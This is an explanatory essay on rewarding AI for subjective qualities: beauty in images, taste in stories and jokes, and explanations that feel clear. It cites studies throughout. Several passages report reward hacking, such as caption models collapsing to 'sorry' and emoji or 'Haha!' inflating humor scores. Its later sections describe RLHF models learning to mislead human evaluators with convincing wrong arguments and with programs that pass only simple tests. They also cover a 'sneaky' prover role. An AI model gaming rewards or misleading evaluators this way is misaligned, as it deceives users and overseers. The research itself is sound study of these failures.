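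The same problem affects image generators. A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), relays the example of one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn either taste easily, but merging their choices gives a target that satisfies neither user. Some developers therefore commit to one taste, which will suit the people who share it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a generator as "opinionated", with a distinctive style that avoids the oversaturated look of many AI pictures.

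### Attractive faces

Raters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with what developers want to measure. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. Participants also rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

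The main test compared only the real photographs in each set, so that faults in the AI images couldn't affect the result. Under both instructions, people tended to rank a photograph higher if they found the face more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The effect was smaller when the instruction mentioned fidelity, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced those ratings.

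Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' rankings to simulate an Elo leaderboard, which ranks image generators by people's choices. They matched real photographs of less attractive faces (34 out of 100 on average) against AI images of more attractive ones (68). Over 10,000 simulations, the AI images finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), the real photographs led by about 12 points. The team picked these faces to show how attractiveness could affect the rankings, so the 124 points don't measure the error in any existing leaderboard.

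Reward models have learned the same preference. The team edited 100 photographs of faces, strengthening or weakening 40 features one at a time, and checked how the scores changed. In four of the five preference models tested, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other feature did, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, where the correlation was 0.30. Editing a face to be more attractive may also change the picture in other ways, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35, in two sets of unedited photographs.

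The preference for attractiveness probably comes from the human choices. PickScore and HPSv2 both adapt CLIP, but attractiveness was not among the five features most strongly correlated with CLIP's own scores. The instructions to raters may matter too, since ImageReward's emphasized personal preference less than Pick-a-Pic's.

Someone who wants a portrait to enjoy looking at may reasonably prefer an attractive face. That preference becomes a mistake when a developer treats the score as a measure of how well a generator draws, or when the user has asked for something else.

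Mannering and colleagues tested the second case with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, and its faces averaged 0.15 on a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1. The team then adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the score from HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. The preference score rose and predicted attractiveness reached 0.87, although the pictures no longer matched the prompt. The attractiveness predictions came from a trained model and are only approximate, but the change is large.

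Developers can correct for a preference like this once they know about it. The team fitted an adjustment that removes most of the link between attractiveness and the score. For faces from one generator, it cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the adjustment needs a model that measures attractiveness, and that model has the biases of its own raters. The adjustment also does nothing about preferences nobody has noticed.

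### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Some users ask for pictures that most people wouldn't find beautiful, such as a blurred street or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied such requests using 300 ordinary image captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or negative emotion. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten one.

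The researchers gave reward models both pictures and the rewritten prompt. They used a large model that can interpret images to judge which picture matched that prompt better, and its judgments agreed strongly with people's. The last column of the table shows how often each reward model gave the better match a higher score. The middle column repeats the correlations from the study of faces and adds MPS, the fifth preference model in that study.

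| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Better match scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 91% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the prettier picture, even though it didn't match the prompt. One prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit image. The picture that matched it scored 0.17, and the clean one scored 11.56. CLIP did much better without any training on preferences, so the prompts weren't simply too hard to interpret. HPSv3's raters were instructed not to judge pictures only by how well they matched the prompt, which may have contributed. PickScore did well here even though its scores are strongly linked to attractiveness, so a scorer can favor pretty faces and still reward a match with an unusual prompt.

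A narrower test used pictures of happy faces that the researchers had edited to look angry, afraid or sad. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy original only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, the image-and-text model that ImageReward is built on, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time without training on preferences.

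Training on such scores can make a generator less likely to depart from conventional beauty, depending on the scorer and the training. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture showed the requested qualities no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore was not significantly worse than the original at following the rewritten prompts.

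Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score famous art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while typical polished AI images get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. This is weaker evidence than the paired tests, because HPSv3 learned from pairs of pictures with the same prompt, and its scores for different subjects may not be comparable. The low score could even be a correct prediction, since someone choosing between two pictures in six seconds might well pick the polished one, but it still wouldn't be a sensible target for a user who wants something like *The Scream*.

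### How HPSv3 filtered out disagreement

Ma and colleagues selected HPSv3's raters with a test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures. To qualify as a rater, a person had to agree with the artists on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. This excludes careless people, but also attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'. About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40.

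The second filter was the 95% confidence threshold that each new pair had to meet before the team trained on it. The effect is easier to see with a simpler rule. Suppose ten people judge each pair, and a pair passes if at least nine agree. If 95% of the population prefers one picture, the pair has a 91% chance of passing. At 70%, the chance is 15%, and at 50%, it is 2%. The few pairs that pass despite dividing the population look almost unanimous in the training data.

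Filtering makes sense if most disagreement comes from carelessness, because it leaves the model with clearer examples. But it also removes pairs that could show where people's tastes differ. Guo and colleagues criticize HPSv3 for this, but they overstate how much was filtered when they write that only pairs above the 95% threshold went into training. About 40% of the training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, and didn't go through this filter.

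### The case for a shared default

People's tastes do overlap, and by different amounts for different things. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. The repeat made it possible to separate lasting preferences from chance. The researchers defined shared taste as the variation between pictures that holds across raters, and private taste as each person's lasting departures from that pattern. The private share of taste is

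private / (private + shared).

For women who rated by their own taste, private taste's share was 0.677/(0.677 + 1.179) = 36% for faces and 1.342/(1.342 + 0.460) = 74% for abstract art. These figures rise to 44% and 79% if differences in how generously people rate also count as private taste. So a single score could capture more than half of these women's taste in faces, but only about a quarter of their taste in abstract art. Most participants were psychology students in Vienna, and all were between 19 and 33, so a more varied group might agree less.

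Shared taste is most useful when a system knows nothing about the user. Someone who types "a dog in a park" hasn't chosen a style, so the generator has to, and a look that most people like is a sensible guess. Likewise, in the example of the three designs, a developer who can't tell which group a new player belongs to does best on average by choosing Z.

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but argue that it should stop when the prompt asks for something else. They report that Google's image generator Nano Banana makes both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well, so a system can have a pleasing default and still follow requests. They also argue that a uniform default pushes users toward the majority's taste. This is plausible, but they tested models and did not measure whether anyone's taste changed.

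### A score for each person

A personalized reward model is trained to predict what one person will choose. MeepleLM partly personalizes its predictions by using five player types, but everyone of the same type gets the same predictions.

*Personalize at Test Time*, which fitted a reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, separates what a picture is like from how much a person cares about it. A shared model scores every picture on 50 qualities, which the researchers derived from about 512 visual attributes such as mood and color palette. Each user then has 50 weights, and the user's reward for a picture is

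weight₁ × quality₁ + … + weight₅₀ × quality₅₀.

For example, suppose there are only two qualities, vivid color and fine detail. Picture A scores 3 for color and 1 for detail, and picture B scores 1 for color and 3 for detail. A user who gives color a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.6 and B a reward of 1.4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap of 1.2 into a 77% chance of choosing A. A user with the opposite weights has a 77% chance of choosing B. Fitting the model to a new user means finding the weights that make that person's past choices most probable, and it doesn't require retraining the image generator.

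Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the choices held out for testing, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by everyone. The gain was at least 5.5 percentage points even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. But 390 of the 631 users had more than 60 training pairs on top of their 50 test pairs, so the average mostly describes people who had made over 110 choices. To help users with less data, the method starts from the population's weights and penalizes large departures from them. This added about one percentage point for users with 21 to 60 training pairs but nothing for those with the fewest.

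Other methods aim to need less data from each user. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, with around 15 people rating each image. A new user rates 15 images, and the predictor finds the five most similar people in its training data and blends what it learned about them. It also uses details such as age and gender. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) instead has a model write likely reasons for a user's past choices, turn them into criteria for that user, and score new pictures by those criteria. Its test set has 75 user records, each with 5 to 15 sets of ranked pictures. A user could read and correct these criteria more easily than 50 numerical weights, but the model guesses the reasons instead of getting them from the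 user.

Personalization has so far helped new users only slightly. The predictor from Maerten and colleagues ordered 66.3% of a new user's pairs correctly, against 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives everyone the same score. Personalization matters most for pairs on which users disagree. On these, the predictor was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data but only 55.2% of the time for new users, and guessing would get 50%. The predictor therefore learns only a little about a person's taste from fifteen ratings. Across all pairs, many of the errors involved pictures that the user had rated almost equally, and accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers left out close pairs.

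### Do people prefer pictures made for them?

*Personalize at Test Time* used its personal rewards to adjust the starting noise of new pictures. The adjusted pictures beat ordinary ones in 63% of comparisons, while pictures made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7%. But GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons, using a profile it had written from ten of each user's past choices. None of the users saw the pictures, so the result shows only that the pictures fit GPT-5.5's description of a user's taste, not that the user would like them.

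Maerten and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 18 prompts for six people from their training data, keeping whichever version led to the picture with the highest predicted rating. They then collected 7,650 comparisons from participants who didn't know how each picture had been made, and summarized them as Elo ratings.

| Pictures | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's taste | 1065 |
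| Tuned to another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Not tuned | 1016 |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

These ratings imply that people would choose a picture tuned to their own taste over an untuned one about 57% of the time, and over one tuned to someone else's taste about 54% of the time. Pictures tuned to other people also beat untuned ones, so some of the improvement came from taste the participants shared. The general scorers made the pictures worse, but this doesn't show that every shared score would, since the personalized predictor had learned from newer images and from these same participants.

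### Getting stuck with early choices

A system that learns someone's taste from a few early choices may keep giving them more of what they chose first. Suppose a new user happens to prefer the more vivid picture in 12 of the first 15 pairs. The system starts making mostly vivid pictures, so the user is usually choosing between two vivid ones. These choices can't show that the user would also have liked muted colors, so they provide no basis for correcting the system's estimate.

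Early choices aren't perfectly stable either. When Leder and colleagues had the same women rate the same pictures a week later, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for abstract art. A profile based on a single afternoon's ratings therefore partly reflects the user's mood at the time.

Maerten and colleagues found that their system kept returning to the same look for each person. In two separate runs for one user, it turned a prompt for raw concrete walls with houseplants into a "mystical forest" with warm light. The researchers take this consistency as evidence that the predictor has learned a stable preference. It may have, but the forest was not what the user had asked for, and someone who makes pictures every week could grow tired of the same look.

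Developers could reduce the risk by sometimes showing pictures whose appeal to the user is uncertain, as Bayesian optimization does when it chooses the next playtest. The user would see more pictures they dislike, but could discover new ones they like. Letting users reset or switch off their profile would also help. *Personalize at Test Time* warns that personalization may reinforce biased preferences, and that a person's history and weights can reveal sensitive information. Neither that study nor the one by Maerten and colleagues followed users over time, so it isn't known how quickly personalization narrows what people see, or whether they mind.

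## Stories and jokes

People can judge a picture in seconds, but a story or a joke is read in order, and each line depends on what came before it. A twist surprises readers only if the story has led them to expect something else. Their earlier reading matters too, because the same joke is less funny the second time. As with games, a formula that works once will therefore please the same readers less as it is repeated, even if each text would still please someone new.

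### An early attempt with GPT-2

Gwern started with poetry in a 2019 experiment but gave it up after a few rounds of training. The poems took too long to rate, and the bad ones each failed differently, often by making no sense. A small reward model seemed unlikely to learn what was wrong with them from comparisons alone.

Gwern switched to folk tunes written as text, expecting that a reward model could at least learn to penalize repetition. Instead, training kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or short phrase over and over. The collapses continued even after Gwern added a blacklist that automatically marked such tunes as losers and tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

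Gwern spent more than 40 hours rating pairs of tunes by hand, listening to only about ten seconds of each tune. Ten seconds is enough to reject a bad opening but not to judge the whole tune. The two tunes in a pair also had nothing in common, so a choice gave little information about what made one better, whereas OpenAI's earlier experiments had compared different continuations of the same opening. Gwern also suspected that the automatic ratings, about 70% of the 25,508 total, did harm. Many of them were for tunes with broken notation, so the reward model may have learned to detect that instead of dull music.

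### Judges trained on readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger supply of ratings, the upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to shared prompts. Each example is a pair of stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

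The best trained judges picked the more popular story 78% of the time. They included a Bradley–Terry reward model and a language model trained to name the winner. The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%. The judges are from 2025, but the test is still in use. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses it and trains judges on people's written critiques.

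Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. The winners often had a twist or surprising humor, while many losers felt dry or confusing. The losers didn't generally have worse grammar, so a program that checked only for errors would miss most of what readers cared about.

The trained judge did worse on new AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared these, they chose the judge's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41% of the time. This gap is small for the best and worst of such a large set, and the judge would probably do even worse on stories it ranked close together. The AI stories may have been too similar for people to have strong preferences, or the judge may have learned patterns that matter mainly on Reddit.

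Upvotes also record how readers reacted to one story among many different ones. A twist stands out if most of the other stories don't have one. If a developer trained a writing model on this judge and the model put a twist in every story, readers would soon expect it.

### A humor judge for cartoons

The New Yorker runs a contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon and others rate how funny the captions are. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, used these ratings to train a Bradley–Terry humor judge. On cartoons it had not seen, the judge picked the funnier caption in 65% of test pairs. Its rankings of all the captions for a cartoon, including many that people rated almost equally, had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with people's ratings, which means it put roughly 56 of every 100 pairs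 in the right order.

One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. People preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", but the judge gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray." The first caption is funny only if the reader sees the hunters as parasites on the animal's skin. The judge also gave lower scores to captions with an @ sign, which usually came before the author's name. Deleting the sign and the name left the joke unchanged but raised the score by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

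Lange then trained a small language model to write captions, first by having it imitate the top tenth of human captions, and then by using reinforcement learning to raise its scores from the judge and on a measure of surprise. According to the judge, the trained model's captions beat human ones about 60% of the time. But 46 people who ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons disagreed with the judge.

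| Source of caption | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% |
| Model after imitation only | 18.9% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 14.7% |

People compared the model's captions with only the top tenth of human captions, while the judge compared them with a general sample. That could explain part of the disagreement. But people also didn't prefer the captions the model wrote after reinforcement learning to those from its earlier version. In direct comparisons, they chose the earlier version's caption 51.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

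### Surprise without a point

Lange's measure of surprise comes from a common theory of humor. A joke sets up an expectation and breaks it, and the listener then finds a second interpretation that makes sense of the surprise. In simplified form, the reward is

log p(cartoon | caption) − log p(caption | cartoon).

A language model estimates both probabilities. The first term rewards captions that make the cartoon easier to predict, which should keep the captions relevant. The second rewards captions that are hard to predict from the cartoon.

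Suppose the cartoon shows a knight at a tailor's. A plain description might have a probability of 0.1 given the cartoon, and the cartoon might have the same probability given the description, for a reward of 0. A good joke might have a probability of 0.001 given the cartoon, and the cartoon a probability of 0.05 given the joke, for a reward of about 3.9. But "knight tailor mirror banana", which isn't a joke, could have a probability of one in a million given the cartoon, and the cartoon a probability of 0.1 given those words, for a reward of about 11.5. The real reward adjusts for length, but it doesn't check whether the surprise makes sense.

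Lange's model hardly changed with small training steps, but with larger ones it went from writing 44 different captions for 44 cartoons to giving the same output for all of them. One version responded to every cartoon with only "sorry". The humor judge often scored such outputs above the model's original captions. Lange added bad examples like these to the judge's training data, but "sorry" still scored higher than real captions, and the judge got worse at telling good human captions apart.

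*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) found a similar weakness in a reward for humor in conversation. A reply passed if it was unlike the ordinary reply a model predicted and closer to what the model predicted when told to expect a twist. Twelve of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled at random. A check for fluent language caught the shuffled replies but also rejected some of the witty ones.

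Larson's other reward measures how likely a language model is to start with laughter when it continues the conversation as the listener. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied that probability by several hundred. Larson therefore removed a list of laughter expressions from both speakers' messages before scoring, but some emoji that weren't on the list still inflated the score. A model trained with the corrected reward improved on a combined score for humor, staying on topic and not repeating itself. The humor part rose by only 0.009, below the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Nobody rated the replies, so it isn't known whether people would find them funnier.

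### When each part works and the joke doesn't

A grader can also use a rubric to score writing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends criteria that a grader can judge in isolation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics with criteria such as clarity, engagement and tone to improve the creative writing of its Kimi K2 model. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) divides a short story's creativity into originality, imagination, engagement and how naturally the story uses three required words. *Writer-R1* (2026) has a model write a rubric for each request, then score the text item by item.

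Suppose a rubric for jokes asks whether the joke is short, uses specific details, sets up an expectation, breaks it at the end and avoids explaining itself. Here is a joke that does all five:

> My neighbor Dennis trained for eleven months to run the Boston Marathon. On the day of the race, he walked to the starting line and became a lamp.

The ending is surprising, but nothing in the setup makes sense of it. Here is another with the same opening:

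> My neighbor Dennis trained for eleven months to run the Boston Marathon. It turns out they already have someone who runs it.

The second meaning of "run" makes this one a joke, though not a great one. Both versions get full marks on the rubric. A developer could add a criterion that the ending must make sense in hindsight, but the grader would have to get the joke to apply it, and the rubric was supposed to make that ability unnecessary.

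A story with vivid images, lively dialogue and a twist can still fail if the twist contradicts what makes the main character interesting. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a rubric for fiction with nine elements, including plot, dialogue and narrative voice, and an older method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, which uses no fixed criteria. The older method allows for qualities that come from how the parts fit together. Rubrics are more useful for catching specific faults, such as leaving out a word the user asked for.

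### A writer and a judge that learn from each other

In self-play, models improve by training against each other, often starting as copies of the same model. One copy could write jokes while another judges them, and both could keep learning without waiting for people to rate the jokes. In an essay on training AI for subjective tasks, anruigu (2026) argues that such a pair would drift away from human taste. The judge would start to reward superficial patterns such as absurdity and random combinations of words. The writer can produce these easily, so it would write more of them, and the judge would then learn from more and more nonsense.

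The drift could be fast. Suppose 10% of the writer's memes are nonsense, and the judge favors nonsense just enough to double its odds in each round of training. After five rounds, 78% would be nonsense. If the judge learns only from its own verdicts on these memes, nothing in its training data will show that people no longer find them funny. The essay suggests regularly retraining on examples that people have labeled as funny, especially when the system is uncertain.

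This is a thought experiment, but there is some related evidence. *SCOPE* (2026) uses self-play on open-ended tasks, with one model writing tasks based on documents and another answering them. Without extra checks, the first model exploited its reward by writing generic tasks unrelated to the documents. Lange's experiment shows that drift can happen even when the judge is fixed. The caption writer repeatedly learned from its own best and worst captions, as ranked by a fixed judge and the measure of surprise. The first round raised the combined score a little, but the next rounds lost the gain. The captions became 2.5 times as long at one setting and turned into a mixture of languages at another.

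Other evidence is more encouraging. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) improved a judge through adversarial training, then used it to train small models to write. Their writing improved, and the automatic scores agreed strongly with human judgments. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through the usual training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, to test whether it also makes them prefer predictable stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point after training. But these models hadn't been trained to judge their own writing, so the result doesn't show that a judge in self-play would be equally stable.

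The wording of the question also mattered. Every model could pick a story over a scrambled copy when asked which was "better", but the trained models failed when asked which was "more creative". One chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A developer who used that model to reward creativity could end up training another model to write gibberish.

### Expert and ordinary readers

The clearest evidence that AI writing can please people comes from imitation, not from any of these rewards. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from top US creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. In one condition, the models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the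 team had also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author being imitated.

The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI: quality | Prompted AI: style | Trained on author: quality | Trained on author: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| 516 general readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

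Lay readers and experts disagreed about prompted AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same design with 131 lay readers and examined the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences contributed to the whole piece.

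Experience probably matters too. A phrase that touches an occasional reader may bore someone who has seen it in fifty manuscripts. Stylistic features, especially clichés, explained about 16% of the link between how recognizable the prompted model's writing was as AI and how much experts disliked it. After training on an author's books, the model used fewer clichés, and this effect almost disappeared.

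Neither group's verdict settles which passages were better. The experts agreed moderately well with one another about the quality of the passages by prompted AI and by people, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had studied in similar programs and had written the human passages themselves, although none judged their own. Their verdicts therefore show what people with that training consider good writing. The general readers scored only 0.08, so their 57% preference for AI does little to predict what any one of them would choose. Still, a publisher who tested short passages on the public could get the opposite answer from one who asked experts.

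All of these readers judged short passages, so the results don't show whether anyone would enjoy a whole novel, or a tenth passage in the same style. The models were from 2024, so the results for prompted AI may be out of date.

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Porter and Machery (2024), which reported that general readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. If those readers also valued clarity, they may have marked down the human poems for being difficult, which a poetry lover might consider a strength.

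In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers generally preferred human translations of books, though most were pleasantly surprised by the AI's work. One reader preferred the AI version despite correctly identifying it as AI. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested whether labeling short stories as human or AI affects their ratings. Stories labeled human averaged 4.72, those labeled AI 4.52 and unlabeled ones 4.37. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with only about 250 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

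### The same story again

A reader who sees one AI story can't tell whether other readers got nearly the same one. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories were by using a different model to calculate the surprisal of each token, or piece of text. Surprisal is higher when the model gives a token a lower probability. After the first stage of assistant training, surprisal per token was 9% lower in stories from the OLMo-2 family and 25% lower in those from the Zephyr family. For Zephyr, this was like going from a choice among about 8 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 5. Later training changed surprisal only slightly.

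Predictable writing isn't necessarily worse, since a scrambled story would be very unpredictable. The measure is also calculated for one story at a time, so it doesn't directly show how similar the stories are. Lange measured variety more directly by having a model write several captions for the same cartoon. In one experiment, where the model could see the cartoons, the share of unique captions fell from 76% to 32% during training. The model was small and its reward was flawed, so the size of the drop may not apply to other systems.

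As with pictures, a judge that scores each text separately can't detect a loss of variety. If one story gets 9 and ten others get 8 each, training favors writing the first story every time. A developer could subtract points for similarity to earlier outputs, but shuffled words would also avoid this penalty, so the score would still need to measure how good the story is.

Some readers want repetition, however. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved writing fiction, much of it for a small group of heavy users. Some of them kept asking for new versions of the same or similar stories over long periods. A penalty for repetition would make the system worse for these users, but someone who asks for a different bedtime story every night would probably welcome it.

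## Explanations that feel clear

Only the reader can report felt understanding, the sense of having understood something. The same is true of fun, but felt understanding can be mistaken, because it implies that the reader can now do something, and a test can check whether they can. Someone might find an explanation of the Moon's phases perfectly clear and still be unable to work out where the Sun is when the Moon is half full.

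### Overrating what we understand

The best-known evidence that people overrate their understanding comes from a 2002 paper by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the study, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

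People's first ratings were modest, at about the middle of the scale, according to the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, interviewed in Cook's *You Do Not Think Alone*. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because people can easily check whether they know a country's capital, but few try to explain how a zipper works until someone asks. Warning people about the test made the drop in ratings smaller but didn't eliminate it, according to a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

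However, the size of the drop isn't a precise measure of the error. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people asked how well they understand how something works may instead rate how well they can use it. Asking people to rate their understanding a second time is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

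### Learning more and feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared how much students felt they had learned with their test results in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups got the same handouts and solutions. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test with 12 multiple-choice questions.

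Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. This means roughly that the average student in an active class outscored two thirds of the lecture students, while 70% of the lecture students rated their own learning higher than that student did.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency, or how smoothly the information is presented. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt that they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for that rating, the type of class made no significant difference to how much they felt they had learned. This isn't very strong evidence, because "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are similar judgments. An earlier experiment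 that the paper cites provides more direct evidence. People watched a five-minute video in which the lecturer either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. They expected to remember more from the fluent version, but the amount they remembered was the same for both.

Other courses have given mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses that relied more on lectures. These were existing courses, though, and may have differed in other ways. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. Deslauriers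 and colleagues also found that how much students felt they had learned was more closely related to their test scores among those who knew more physics. If more advanced students are better judges, the feeling of having learned is least reliable in beginners, who most need explanations.

A system rewarded whenever a reader calls its writing clear would learn to write like the fluent lecturer. Some of this would help, since short sentences and a sensible order make a text easier to learn from. But the system could also raise its score by leaving out a difficult step or an awkward exception, and a beginner wouldn't know anything was missing. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval has the same problem unless it also tests what those users learned.

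### Wrong answers that sound right

Training on approval can also make false answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

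For the reading task, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the team rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

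| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models' training than before.

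Before training, the models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. After training, these arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the models invented was more believable. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

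These were 2023-era models, and people with more time would have caught more of the errors. The evaluators also judged the answers' correctness, not their clarity. But if people accept a false argument after checking it against the passage, a reader who only rates its clarity is unlikely to notice the error.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding only correctness can make a model's explanations harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school math problems, rewarding only the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

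To keep the solutions readable, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones when it played the "helpful" role and incorrect ones when it played the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

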